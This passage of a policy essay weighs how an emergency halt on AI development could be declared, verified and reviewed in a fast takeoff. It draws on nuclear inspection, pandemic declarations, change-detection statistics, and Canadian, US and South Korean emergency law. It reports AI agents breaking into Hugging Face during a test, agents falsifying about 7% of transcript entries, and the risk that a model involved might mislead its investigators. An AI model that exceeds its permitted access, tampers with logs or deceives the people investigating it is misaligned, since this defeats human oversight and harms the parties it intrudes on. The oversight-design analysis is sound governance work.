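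| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved |

All these deadlines start when the company knows something. None of them limits how long a company may take to notice, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. If the five-day EU deadline had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the five days would have started on about 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, and the weeks before that would not have counted.

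Rules differ in how they cover models used only inside a company. The two state laws do cover them, and require companies to publish safety frameworks that address internal use. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which is too seldom for a fast takeoff.

But most of California's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and New York's amended law largely uses the same categories. IFP concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in.

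The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit that incident better, but it is limited by the scope of the AI Act. Under an introductory clause of the Act, the duties on model providers should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. On that reading, a model that only does AI research might be exempt, at least until it broke into something. Chan and colleagues judge that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which measurements companies must report.

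Two bills in Congress would close part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research. This requirement comes closest to what an emergency clause needs, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt.

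Even a perfect reporting law provides only the company's own account of events. In the July case, reporting took two of the 44 days, so cutting it to one day would barely have changed the total. But in the Australian case, a three-day deadline starting at the breach would have saved about three months.

### Nuclear inspectors and health committees

Verifiers in other fields work to deadlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses that estimate to set a *timeliness goal*, the longest that a diversion should go undetected, which largely determines how often inspectors visit.

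| Material | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure oxides or similar compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA gives more attention to material that is closer to a weapon, and a testing institute could do the same with models that are closer to automating AI research. But in the top row, a country could finish the parts three weeks before the date by which inspectors aim to notice that anything is missing. The IAEA accepted that gap even though it has permanent staff, legal rights of access and material that it can weigh.

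The time it takes to shape plutonium metal also stays much the same from year to year. In a fast takeoff the equivalent time would keep shrinking, so a fixed schedule of inspections would fall behind. Inspectors could instead visit each time software had improved by as much as it now does in three months. That would mean a visit every three months at today's pace and every nine days at ten times that pace. This schedule would depend on measuring the pace correctly, which is one of the harder things to verify.

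A formal finding can take years even after a suspected violation is detected. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. IAEA officials first visited in February 2003, and the agency's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations until September 2005. Further inspections, negotiations and disagreement among governments about what to do took up most of those three years.

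The World Health Organization (WHO) had similar trouble with Ebola. Its Director-General can declare an international health emergency after a separate committee of outside experts assesses the evidence. A French laboratory identified the virus in samples from Guinea in March 2014, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. The committee did not meet until 6 August. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement, by which time more than 900 people had died.

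WHO moved faster with COVID-19. It learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were divided on whether the outbreak already qualified as an emergency, so they met again a week later. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after WHO learned of the cluster.

The Ebola declaration was delayed because the experts could not give advice until the Director-General called them together, and the Director-General had no deadline for doing so. Laboratory work did not cause the delay. An AI clause could avoid this problem by requiring the verifier to meet automatically and to answer "yes", "no" or "not yet" within a set number of days, but it could not make the members agree, as the January meeting shows.

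WHO's declarations let it issue recommendations but give it no power to close a border or a business. A finding that let a government shut down some of the world's most valuable companies would attract far more lobbying, and the verifier's members would have more reason to wait for another test.

### Can verification be made faster?

Supporters of independent checks can reasonably reply that the delays of 2026 came from arrangements people improvised after something went wrong, and that better preparation could remove many of those delays.

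In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed resident inspectors, regular interviews of AI company staff, and a hotline answered by people who understand AI emergencies. In their scenario, worried employees don't know whom to call. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and to the federal agency that supervises national banks. IFP wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place its own staff inside AI companies.

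A resident inspector would have avoided the eight days spent agreeing access in July. The inspector might also have heard about the odd behaviour in late May and, unlike the busy managers, would have had a reason to report it. Broad access of this kind is already possible. METR (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. A government with a resident team could have asked for the same assessment again the week after any alarm.

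Relying on a company's goodwill for access can affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues say that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of access would have less reason to fear offending a company. They could still grow too close to the people they work beside, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors may stay at one plant.

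A company could help a verifier notice problems sooner by continuously sending it figures on how much research the company's AI systems do, how much computing power they use and how often they break rules. In July, however, OpenAI already had much of the relevant data, but the people who saw the early signs did not understand their importance or tell the right managers. A government office receiving such data could fail in the same way.

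The records also have to be usable. OpenAI's transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators had to develop a way to estimate it. Agreeing on a format beforehand would have saved them this work, but it would not have stopped agents from tampering with the records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Keeping logs where agents cannot reach them would help more than providing logs faster.

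Automated tests can give an answer within hours, but only if someone has already built a good test, which is hard. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks, but its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of them can be solved in the standard set-up. A law triggered by a score of 80% would never take effect unless the models cheated, however capable they became. Tests also become less useful as models improve, as the early comparisons of Mythos Preview showed, so a trigger tied to one named test could be obsolete before anyone used it.

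AI assistance could speed up the middle of the process the most. The July investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not have read them in six days, or even six months, so AI agents did most of the reading. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access.

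The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if it was misleading them. A permanent verifier could reduce this risk by running models from several companies on its own computers, and by planting known problems in the records to see whether its AI agents found them. People would still have to check the most important claims by hand, and faster AI research would not by itself speed up that work.

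A well-prepared verifier would take about ten days, by a rough estimate. This assumes that live data and a resident inspector cut noticing and reporting to one day, and that access takes no time. Examining the records takes six days, as long as the July investigators spent on site. Interpretation, corrections from the company and a confidential finding take another three. The estimate is probably optimistic, because those investigators also did a lot of work between visits.

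Ten days would be a great improvement on 44, and would leave plenty of time if the alarm came when AI progress had only doubled in speed. At an eightfold pace, about two weeks would remain and a halt would take one of them to carry out, so the finding would arrive about three days too late.

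## Weighing delay against false alarms

When an independent finding would come too late, whoever holds the emergency power has to act on weaker evidence or not act at all. How weak that evidence can reasonably be depends on the harm from acting on a false alarm and the harm from failing to act in a real emergency.

### How likely the danger has to be

Call the cost of acting wrongly C_F (for a false alarm) and the cost of failing to act C_M (for a missed danger). If the probability of danger is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

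p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Weather forecasters have long used this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977 on when to prepare for bad weather. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, apply it to an imaginary river town. Missing a flood that covers the causeway is about as bad as a false alarm, so the town should warn of one when its probability reaches 50%. Missing a flood that closes the school is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold drops to 25%. Missing one that cuts off a third of the town is four times as bad, so the threshold is 20%.

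If failing to halt a dangerous AI project would do 50 times as much harm as a needless halt, then halting minimizes expected harm when the probability that the project is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

With a threshold that low, most declarations could be false even if the declarer is honest and careful. Suppose a testing institute makes 10,000 assessments, ten of which involve a real danger. Its test detects 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 4.5% of the harmless cases. That gives nine true alarms and about 450 false ones, so each alarm has about a 2% chance of being real. The rule still requires acting on every alarm, because 450 needless halts do no more harm than nine missed disasters would, counting each disaster as 50 times as harmful as a halt (9 × 50 = 450).

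This makes abuse hard to spot. If an honest minister is wrong 49 times out of 50, a false declaration is hardly evidence of bad faith. Companies and the public might also stop taking halts seriously long before the 450th. The rule leaves out this effect because it treats each decision as if it were the only one.

The equivalent rule in medicine is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), few doctors use this rule because the thresholds it gives seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice. A minister might likewise refuse to halt an industry over a 2% risk, even if the calculation favoured a halt.

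The opposite worry is that a minister gets to choose how to weigh the harms. If the minister says a missed danger would be a million times worse than a needless halt, a one-in-a-million chance of danger is enough to justify a halt, and almost any new model could meet that threshold. A legislature that wants the threshold to constrain the minister has to fix the ratio itself.

The decision to declare an emergency should also account for the risk that the emergency never ends. Suppose permanent emergency rule would be as bad as missing a real danger, and each would be 50 times as bad as a needless halt. If one declaration in a hundred led to permanent rule, the probability of danger needed to justify a declaration would rise only from 2% to 3%. If one in ten did, it would rise to about 12%. Even at one in a hundred, though, 50 declarations would carry about a 40% chance of permanent emergency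 rule.

### How long to wait for more evidence

The rule so far leaves out the option of waiting a little longer to learn more. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to warn of an attack now or wait for more signals. A warning that leaves too little time for the planned response counts as a missed warning. They apply the model to Pearl Harbor and conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was very informative, though people misread it at the time. An AI company that suddenly stopped sending its usual monitoring data might deserve the same attention.

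Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. The aim is to use noisy data to detect a change that comes at an unknown time, soon after it happens and without too many false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the classic method, which E. S. Page called CuSum, for "cumulative sum". Each day's data get a positive score if they fit "the change has happened" better than "nothing has changed", and a negative score if they don't. CuSum adds up the scores and raises the alarm when the total passes a set level. It resets any negative total to zero, so that a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit for later evidence to overcome.

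No method gives the shortest delay for every possible date of the change. Gary Lorden therefore looked in 1971 for the method with the shortest delay in the worst case, and showed that Page's comes as close as any can when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. The average delay of such an alarm is roughly

delay ≈ ln(T) / D

Here T is the average number of days between false alarms while nothing has changed, ln is the natural logarithm, and D is the average amount of information that a day's data provide about the change once it has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses the formula to detect when an AI model starts making things up, explains that the alarm needs to accumulate ln(T) units of evidence, and each observation adds D units. If D is 0.2, a typical day after the change multiplies the odds that it has happened by about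 1.2.

| Average time between false alarms (T) | Information per day (D) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (3,650 days) | 0.2 | 41 days |
| 100 days | 0.2 | 23 days |
| 10 years (3,650 days) | 0.4 | 21 days |
| 100 days | 0.4 | 12 days |

Accepting 36 times as many false alarms saves 18 days, while doubling D saves about 20 days and adds none. A government would have to accept a false alarm about every 60 days to save as much time by relaxing the standard alone.

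Those days matter in the scenario where the point of no return comes at ten times today's pace of progress. If the alarm is meant to detect when progress reaches five times today's pace, about eight weeks remain from then until the point of no return. With D at 0.2, the strict alarm would sound 41 days into that period. A halt takes a week to carry out, so eight days would remain for checking, but even a well-prepared verifier needs about ten. With D at 0.4, the verifier would have four weeks.

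The formula assumes that each day's data are independent of the last, that people know what the data look like before and after the change, that the change happens once and abruptly, and that false alarms are rare. Most of these assumptions would fit AI monitoring poorly. Nobody has data from a fast takeoff, so the "after" pattern is a guess, and progress would probably speed up gradually. Daily readings can also repeat one another. If an institute gets one new measurement a week and copies it into seven daily reports, the strict alarm takes 41 weeks instead of 41 days.

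A value of 0.2 for D may be optimistic too. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy series shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which gives a D of only 0.005. Nobody could see the change on a graph, and a well-designed alarm takes about 500 observations to detect it.

### Tests that fall behind

Adding a second, independent source of data that is as informative as the first doubles D. A company's benchmark results and an inspector's copy of them would not count as two independent sources, but the benchmark results and an inspector's interviews with staff might.

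Monitoring can also get worse as AI improves, because D is close to zero when nobody can test for a danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this with a danger scale from 0 to 10. AI systems climb one point per time step, and evaluators want to know when a system passes 5. If tests are equally good along the whole scale, quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5.

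Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have hardly any tests for dangers above 6. The weaker programme now has a 40% chance of missing the crossing, up from just under 10%. If the danger threshold lies beyond the range of the good tests, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. They chose these numbers for illustration, and their model has no false positives, so it covers only the delay half of the trade-off. Still, the results give drafters a reason to check what tests exist just above a trigger as well as just below it.

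This model measures the lag in steps of AI progress. In a fast takeoff, each step would take less time and evaluators would have less time to build the next test, so the lag could grow just when the alarm mattered most.

Testing only after someone notices an improvement may come too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's plan to repeat its risk assessment when a model shows "meaningful new capabilities", because by then the jump may be larger than the safeguards can handle. Tests at fixed steps of computing power would not depend on anyone noticing an improvement first.

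### Harm that grows and halts that end

The formula counts each day of delay equally, but in a feedback loop the fortieth day could do far more harm than the first. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes the engineer Vincent Poor's version of the problem, in which the penalty for delay grows exponentially. The best alarm then comes earlier than it would if each day carried the same penalty, according to *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026).

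Waiting 41 days is 1.8 times as bad as waiting 23 if harm builds up at a steady rate, and about six times as bad if it doubles every week. Faster growth strengthens the case for a laxer standard, but it strengthens the case for better monitoring just as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off the source can prevent further damage but may leave earlier damage in place. It adds that people can shut systems down as a precaution, in response to warning signals, before they understand the underlying problem.

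A measure that is easy to undo needs less evidence. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when they think it fairly unlikely, but want near certainty before starting very toxic chemotherapy, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* notes. Deleting a model is more like the chemotherapy than pausing its training run is, since the company can usually resume a paused run from a saved copy.

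The table below keeps the harm from missing the danger at 50 times that of a needless 30-day halt, and assumes that the harm from a needless halt is proportional to its length.

| Length of halt | Cost if needless | Probability of danger required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 1 | 2% |
| 1 year | 12 | 19% |

The first row overstates the benefit of a short halt, because three days without training will not avert a disaster by themselves. They only give time to find out whether a longer halt is justified. The longer halt should have to meet a higher standard of evidence. Otherwise a minister could order ten three-day halts in a row and get a 30-day halt on evidence that justified only three days. A short halt can also do permanent harm, for example by interrupting a hospital's software or letting a foreign competitor pull ahead.

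Taggart and Wilke design a graded system of this kind for weather warnings. The warning level can rise as a hazard gets closer, even if its probability stays the same, and it never falls when the hazard becomes more likely or more severe. They also found that a system that assesses each severity category separately can fail to warn when it should. If a "moderate", a "severe" and an "extreme" storm each have a 9% chance, and the threshold for each category is 10%, the system issues no warning, although the chance of at least a moderate storm is 27%. An AI clause that lists several routes to catastrophe could fail in the same way if each route had to meet the threshold on its own.

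### When the declarer wants an emergency

All these calculations assume honest signals. Blum and Paté-Cornell state that their analyst and the decision-maker share the same preferences, and leave conflicts of interest aside. But an emergency clause has to work even when whoever declares the emergency would gain from one.

Such a declarer can get a false alarm without faking any data. If a ministry watches 50 independent indicators, and each raises a false alarm once in ten years, one of them will do so about every 73 days. A minister who wants an emergency can wait for the next false alarm and not mention the other 49 indicators. Making each alarm strict enough that all 50 together produce one false alarm in ten years would add about 20 days of delay with D at 0.2. This would work only if the minister had to publish the list of indicators beforehand.

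Dishonesty can also hide a real danger. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a barrier to good testing, with people on a tight deadline dismissing the first warnings as false positives. Engineers have studied false and suppressed alarms in networks where an attacker may control some of the sensors. One remedy in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) is to raise the final alarm only after at least two sensors have raised their own. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) requires as many alarms as there are honest sensors. With five monitors, one of them corrupt, four would have to raise alarms at once. The corrupt monitor could then neither raise the final alarm alone nor block it, but the system might have to wait for the slowest honest monitor.

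Agreement among monitors doesn't help much if the declarer can expect to profit from raising false alarms. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how profit can undermine a sound test. A company pays $10 million for a drug trial that approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless, although the test has not changed.

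Their remedy is to ensure that someone with no real case cannot expect to profit. In the billion-dollar example, cutting wrongful approvals from 5% to 0.5% is enough. For an emergency clause, the penalty for failing review must be large enough that an unfounded declaration has no expected gain. If such a declaration has a 5% chance of surviving review, the penalty must be at least one nineteenth of what the declarer would gain if it survived. At a 50% chance, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain, and larger still if the declarer also benefits during the review.

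However, penalizing every false declaration would mostly punish honest people, because honest declarations at a 2% bar are usually false. Taggart and Wilke's scoring system avoids this by matching the penalties to the bar. At a 20% bar, a forecaster loses 0.2 points for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss, so honest forecasters score best on average. At a 2% bar, the penalty for a false alarm would be only 0.02 points, which is fair to an honest official but would not deter a minister who stood to gain a lot from emergency powers.

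Heavy penalties should therefore be reserved for hiding evidence or reporting it selectively, which only an audit can find. If auditors catch this one time in four, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain to deter it. Auditors would need the complete record, including the tests that found nothing, from someone other than the declarer.

A declarer who gathers evidence over time also has the advantage of choosing when to stop. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes contracts in which someone with no real case cannot expect a profit, whenever they stop. The contracts use a measure of evidence. If there is no real case, this measure has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose the declarer must give up one unit of value to declare an emergency. The clause could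 then grant powers worth 10 units when the evidence reaches 20, and powers worth another 50 when it reaches 100. A declarer with no case would expect to gain at most 10/20 + 50/100 = 1 unit, which is no more than they gave up.

These contracts let the declarer choose when to stop, but not which data to report, so they still need the audit. They also need someone who can impose the penalty. A declarer who expects to rule permanently has little reason to fear it, because nobody would be able to impose it. Drafters can still reduce what such a declarer stands to gain, for instance by making the power stop-only.

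## Declaring first and being reviewed afterwards

A ten-day check followed by a one-week halt takes 17 days, which is too long when only two weeks remain, but the two steps fit if they overlap. The minister orders the halt on day 1, companies finish carrying it out on day 7, and the testing institute reports on day 10. The drawback is that for ten days companies obey an order that only the minister has checked.

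### Five settings

Drafters of a provisional self-declaration clause have to decide who may declare, how soon they must report it, who reviews the declaration, whether it lapses or continues without confirmation, and what happens if the reviewer finds it unjustified. In the invented AI clause, the minister might declare at once and send the evidence to the institute the same day. The halt might lapse on day 30 unless the institute had confirmed it, and the government might owe the companies compensation if the institute found no danger.

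An emergency clause can accidentally leave the declarer's decision without any required review. The US National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency with a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such resolutions unconstitutional, as Just Security recounts, which removed the check but left the president's power in place. Drafters can prevent this by providing that the emergency power also ends if a court strikes down the review.

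When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session, and President Abraham Lincoln acted without its authority and asked for approval afterwards. He enlarged the army and navy and let generals suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge rule on the detention, although the Constitution lets only Congress suspend it. When Congress met on 4 July, Lincoln argued that necessity had justified these steps, whether or not they were strictly legal. Congress approved the military orders in August but did not pass a law on habeas corpus until March 1863.

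The advantage of this arrangement is that officials who have to break the law to act will probably do so only when they are sure, and the ordinary rule stays in place for the next case. But Lincoln faced no deadline, and by July Congress was voting on a war nearly twelve weeks old, when refusing approval would have meant disowning an army in the field. The arrangement would also work badly in an AI emergency, because a minister who wants to halt training needs private companies to comply, whereas Lincoln commanded soldiers. The companies' lawyers could use up the whole decision window contesting an order with no legal basis.

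### Emergency surveillance in the United States

American investigators normally need an order from a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, before they listen to a suspected foreign agent's calls. In an emergency, the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the Attorney General start surveillance at once after determining that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If no order is granted, the surveillance must end within those seven days, or sooner if the judge refuses the application.

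Investigators can't forget what they have already heard, so if no order follows, the law bars most uses of it. Nobody may use the information as evidence in a court or before an agency or legislative committee. Federal officials may not use what they learned about an American in any other way without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because it points to a threat of death or serious injury. The ban's weakness is that the Attorney General also assesses whether officials obey it.

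Congress has extended the deadline for filing an application twice, from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Legislators might also extend a short deadline in an AI clause.

The statistics don't make clear how strict the court is. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved surveillance in all 250 final applications that asked for it. But the government normally has to submit a draft a week before the final application, and the courts' administrators count drafts. By their count, which also includes applications for physical searches, the judges received 257 drafts. They granted 157 as proposed, changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely, which means they changed or refused 39%.

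The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had refused only 21 applications in roughly 40 years, then refused 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017. Some of that increase may come from a change in what was counted. None of these figures separates emergency applications from ordinary ones.

The seven-day deadline is realistic because the judge only has to decide whether the facts in the application give probable cause to suspect one target, and does not have to test those facts in a laboratory. A reviewer of an AI halt could similarly decide in a week whether the minister's evidence, if accurate, would justify the order. Checking whether the evidence is accurate would take longer.

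### Canada's emergency of 2022

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the federal cabinet declare a public order emergency. The cabinet must believe, on reasonable grounds, that threats to the country's security have created a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The declaration takes effect the same day and expires after 30 days unless the cabinet extends it.

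The *Emergencies Act* requires ministers to give both Houses their reasons within seven sitting days of declaring an emergency. Either House can end the emergency by voting against it. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force their House to debate ending it, with a vote after at most ten hours of debate. Once an emergency is over, the government must start a public inquiry within 60 days, and the inquiry's report is due within 360.

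Despite the 30-day limit, an emergency does not necessarily end if Parliament fails to vote. The Act sets no deadline for the confirmation vote, so the emergency stays in force during a long debate. The cabinet can also continue a declaration repeatedly, for up to 30 days each time, and each continuation takes effect before Parliament votes on it.

The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, had blocked central Ottawa with trucks for weeks, and others had blockaded border crossings. The emergency measures banned some public assemblies and ordered banks to freeze the assets of people involved. Police gave banks information on about 57 people and organisations, and the banks froze about 257 accounts, according to Canadian Lawyer.

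Parliament's review started quickly. According to the record on openparliament.ca, ministers tabled their reasons two days after the declaration. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration five days later by 185 votes to 151, according to Courthouse Libraries BC. The cabinet revoked it on day 9, before the Senate had voted. Later reviewers took far longer and disagreed with one another.

| Reviewer | Result | Time since the declaration |
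|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | Confirmed | 7 days |
| Public inquiry | Justified | 1 year |
| Federal Court | Unlawful | Almost 2 years |
| Federal Court of Appeal | Unlawful | Almost 4 years |
| Supreme Court of Canada | Agreed to hear the government's appeal | 4 years and 8 months |

Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, found "with reluctance" that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, according to CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*. He did not consider the factual basis overwhelming and said that reasonable, informed people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023).

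The courts disagreed. In January 2024 the Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. According to the summary in its decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that national security was threatened or that existing laws were inadequate. The judges also found that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

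Missing evidence counted heavily against the government. Canada's security service had advised that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat to national security. The cabinet was free to disagree and could have asked for another assessment. The last memorandum to the prime minister promised a more detailed assessment, but nobody had written it, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a legal commentary whose author had assisted one of the challengers' lawyers. The head of the civil service admitted this at the inquiry in November 2022, nine months after the House of Commons voted.

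The government now argues that the courts judged it with hindsight. It says judges should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The appeal judges would reply that their test was nearly the same. They said they asked whether the cabinet had acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds, and they thought its evidence at the time was too weak.

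An AI clause needs to state clearly what evidence a reviewer should use. When the threshold for acting is low, most honest declarations may turn out to be false alarms, and a reviewer who considered only whether the danger was real would rule against all the false alarms. The reviewer should use the evidence available when the emergency was declared to judge whether the declaration was lawful, and everything learned since to decide whether the halt should continue.

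Bronskill (2026) reports in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies* that the Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, and also accepted cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. The docket in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) sets filing dates up to May 2027 but no hearing date. For now, the ruling that the declaration was unlawful stands, but there is still no final verdict almost five years after the nine-day emergency.

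### One night in South Korea

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires the president to notify the National Assembly without delay, and to lift martial law if a majority of all its members request it. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law (Library of Congress, 2024). They voted at around 1 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration (The Korea Times, 2025). Yoon announced early that morning that he was lifting martial law (photograph in The Asia Business Daily, *Bar Association and Minbyeon Issue Urgent Statement on Martial Law*).

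Legislators could move this fast because they could tell without an expert whether the country was at war or facing an armed rebellion. It would be harder for them to judge whether an AI model could do research on its own.

The review also came close to failing. Soldiers tried to enter the Assembly's main building while members were gathering, as The Asia Business Daily reported that night. The vote needed 151 members, so keeping 40 of the 190 outside would have blocked it. Martial law would then have stayed in force, because the constitution gives it no end date. Even a successful vote does not end it directly. According to The Asia Business Daily, the Supreme Court's position is that martial law continues until the president lifts it. Yoon complied within hours, but if a president had refused, the Assembly would have had no soldiers to enforce its legal right.

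The three systems differ most in what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

| Setting | US emergency surveillance | Canadian public order emergency | South Korean martial law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarer | Attorney General | Federal cabinet | President |
| Report due | To a judge at once, with an application within 7 days | To both Houses within 7 sitting days | To the Assembly without delay |
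| Main reviewer | A judge of the surveillance court | Parliament, then an inquiry, and the courts if someone sues | National Assembly |
| Default | Ends by day 7 | Continues to day 30, and the cabinet can extend it | Continues |
| Adverse finding | Surveillance stops and officials lose most uses of the information | A vote against it in either House ends it that day | The president has to lift it |

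### The argument for acting first

The case for provisional self-declaration rests on five premises:

1. The declarer can see the danger and act on it before a reviewer could confirm it.
2. The first measures can be undone.
3. The reviewer is independent and gets the facts.
4. An adverse finding costs the declarer something.
5. If the reviewer says nothing, the measure ends.

If all five conditions hold, a mistaken declaration wastes a limited amount of work, and a dishonest one gains the declarer little. The conditions also depend on one another. For example, an excellent reviewer is little use if the damage is already permanent, and a heavy penalty won't deter a declarer who controls the evidence. A fast takeoff makes each condition harder to meet.

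### Who sees the danger first

The minister will rarely be the first to see a jump in AI capability. In the July break-in, Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. Canada's cabinet overrode the judgement of its own security service. If the person declaring an emergency knows less than the reviewer, there seems little reason to let them declare it before the review.

The argument can still hold despite this, because whoever declares the emergency needs a faster decision more than better information. A resident inspector at an AI company might see something alarming in the morning and tell the minister by noon. The minister could act that afternoon, even though the inspector's colleagues would need ten days to confirm what the inspector saw.

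A clause could build on this by letting the minister declare an emergency only after receiving a written alarm from someone with access to the company's systems. The alarm would not have to be a finding, and a 2% chance of danger might be enough. A minister could still pressure a friendly inspector, but the reviewer would have a named person and a dated document to examine. An inspector too close to the company could also block a justified halt by keeping quiet, so the clause should accept an alarm from any of several people.

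### Measures that nobody can undo

Later review works best when the action can be undone. A bank can unfreeze an account, for example, although the owner may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A halt on AI training is harder to reverse. The company can restart from a saved copy, but if progress is running at eight times today's pace, a 30-day halt loses it what would be eight months of progress today. If a rival kept working during that time, no later ruling could restore the company's lead.

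Halting every company at once would protect their relative positions inside the country, but not against foreign competitors. A shorter halt would help more. In ten days at the same pace, a company would lose about 80 days of progress, which is still a lot, but it would be more likely to recover.

A later review cannot fully undo a government takeover of an AI company, because an official who has copied a model or read the company's research plans keeps that knowledge after the emergency ends. American surveillance law addresses the same problem by restricting how officials may use information from surveillance that no judge approved. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to enforce, because a government could use what it had learned inside a secret project. Before review, the government should therefore only be able to order companies to stop work, and the order should require them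 to preserve their models and logs.

South Korea illustrates a worse kind of accomplished fact, in which the emergency measure disables the reviewer. An order to halt AI could do this by accident. The investigators of the July break-in relied on AI agents to read most of the records, so an order that shut down the models behind those agents would have stopped the investigation too. A halt order needs to exempt the reviewer's own systems, with limits tight enough that nobody else can use the exemption to continue AI research.

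### Deferential judges and secret evidence

Judges often defer to governments on national security. Jain (2026) explains in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* that US courts frequently decline to review the president's national security decisions, treating them as political questions. The commentary in Administrative Law Matters calls the Canadian rulings remarkable because such deference is common, but adds that the emergency was long over by the time the judges ruled. A judge ruling on day 5 of an AI halt, with officials warning of catastrophe if it ended, would be under much more pressure to let the halt stand.

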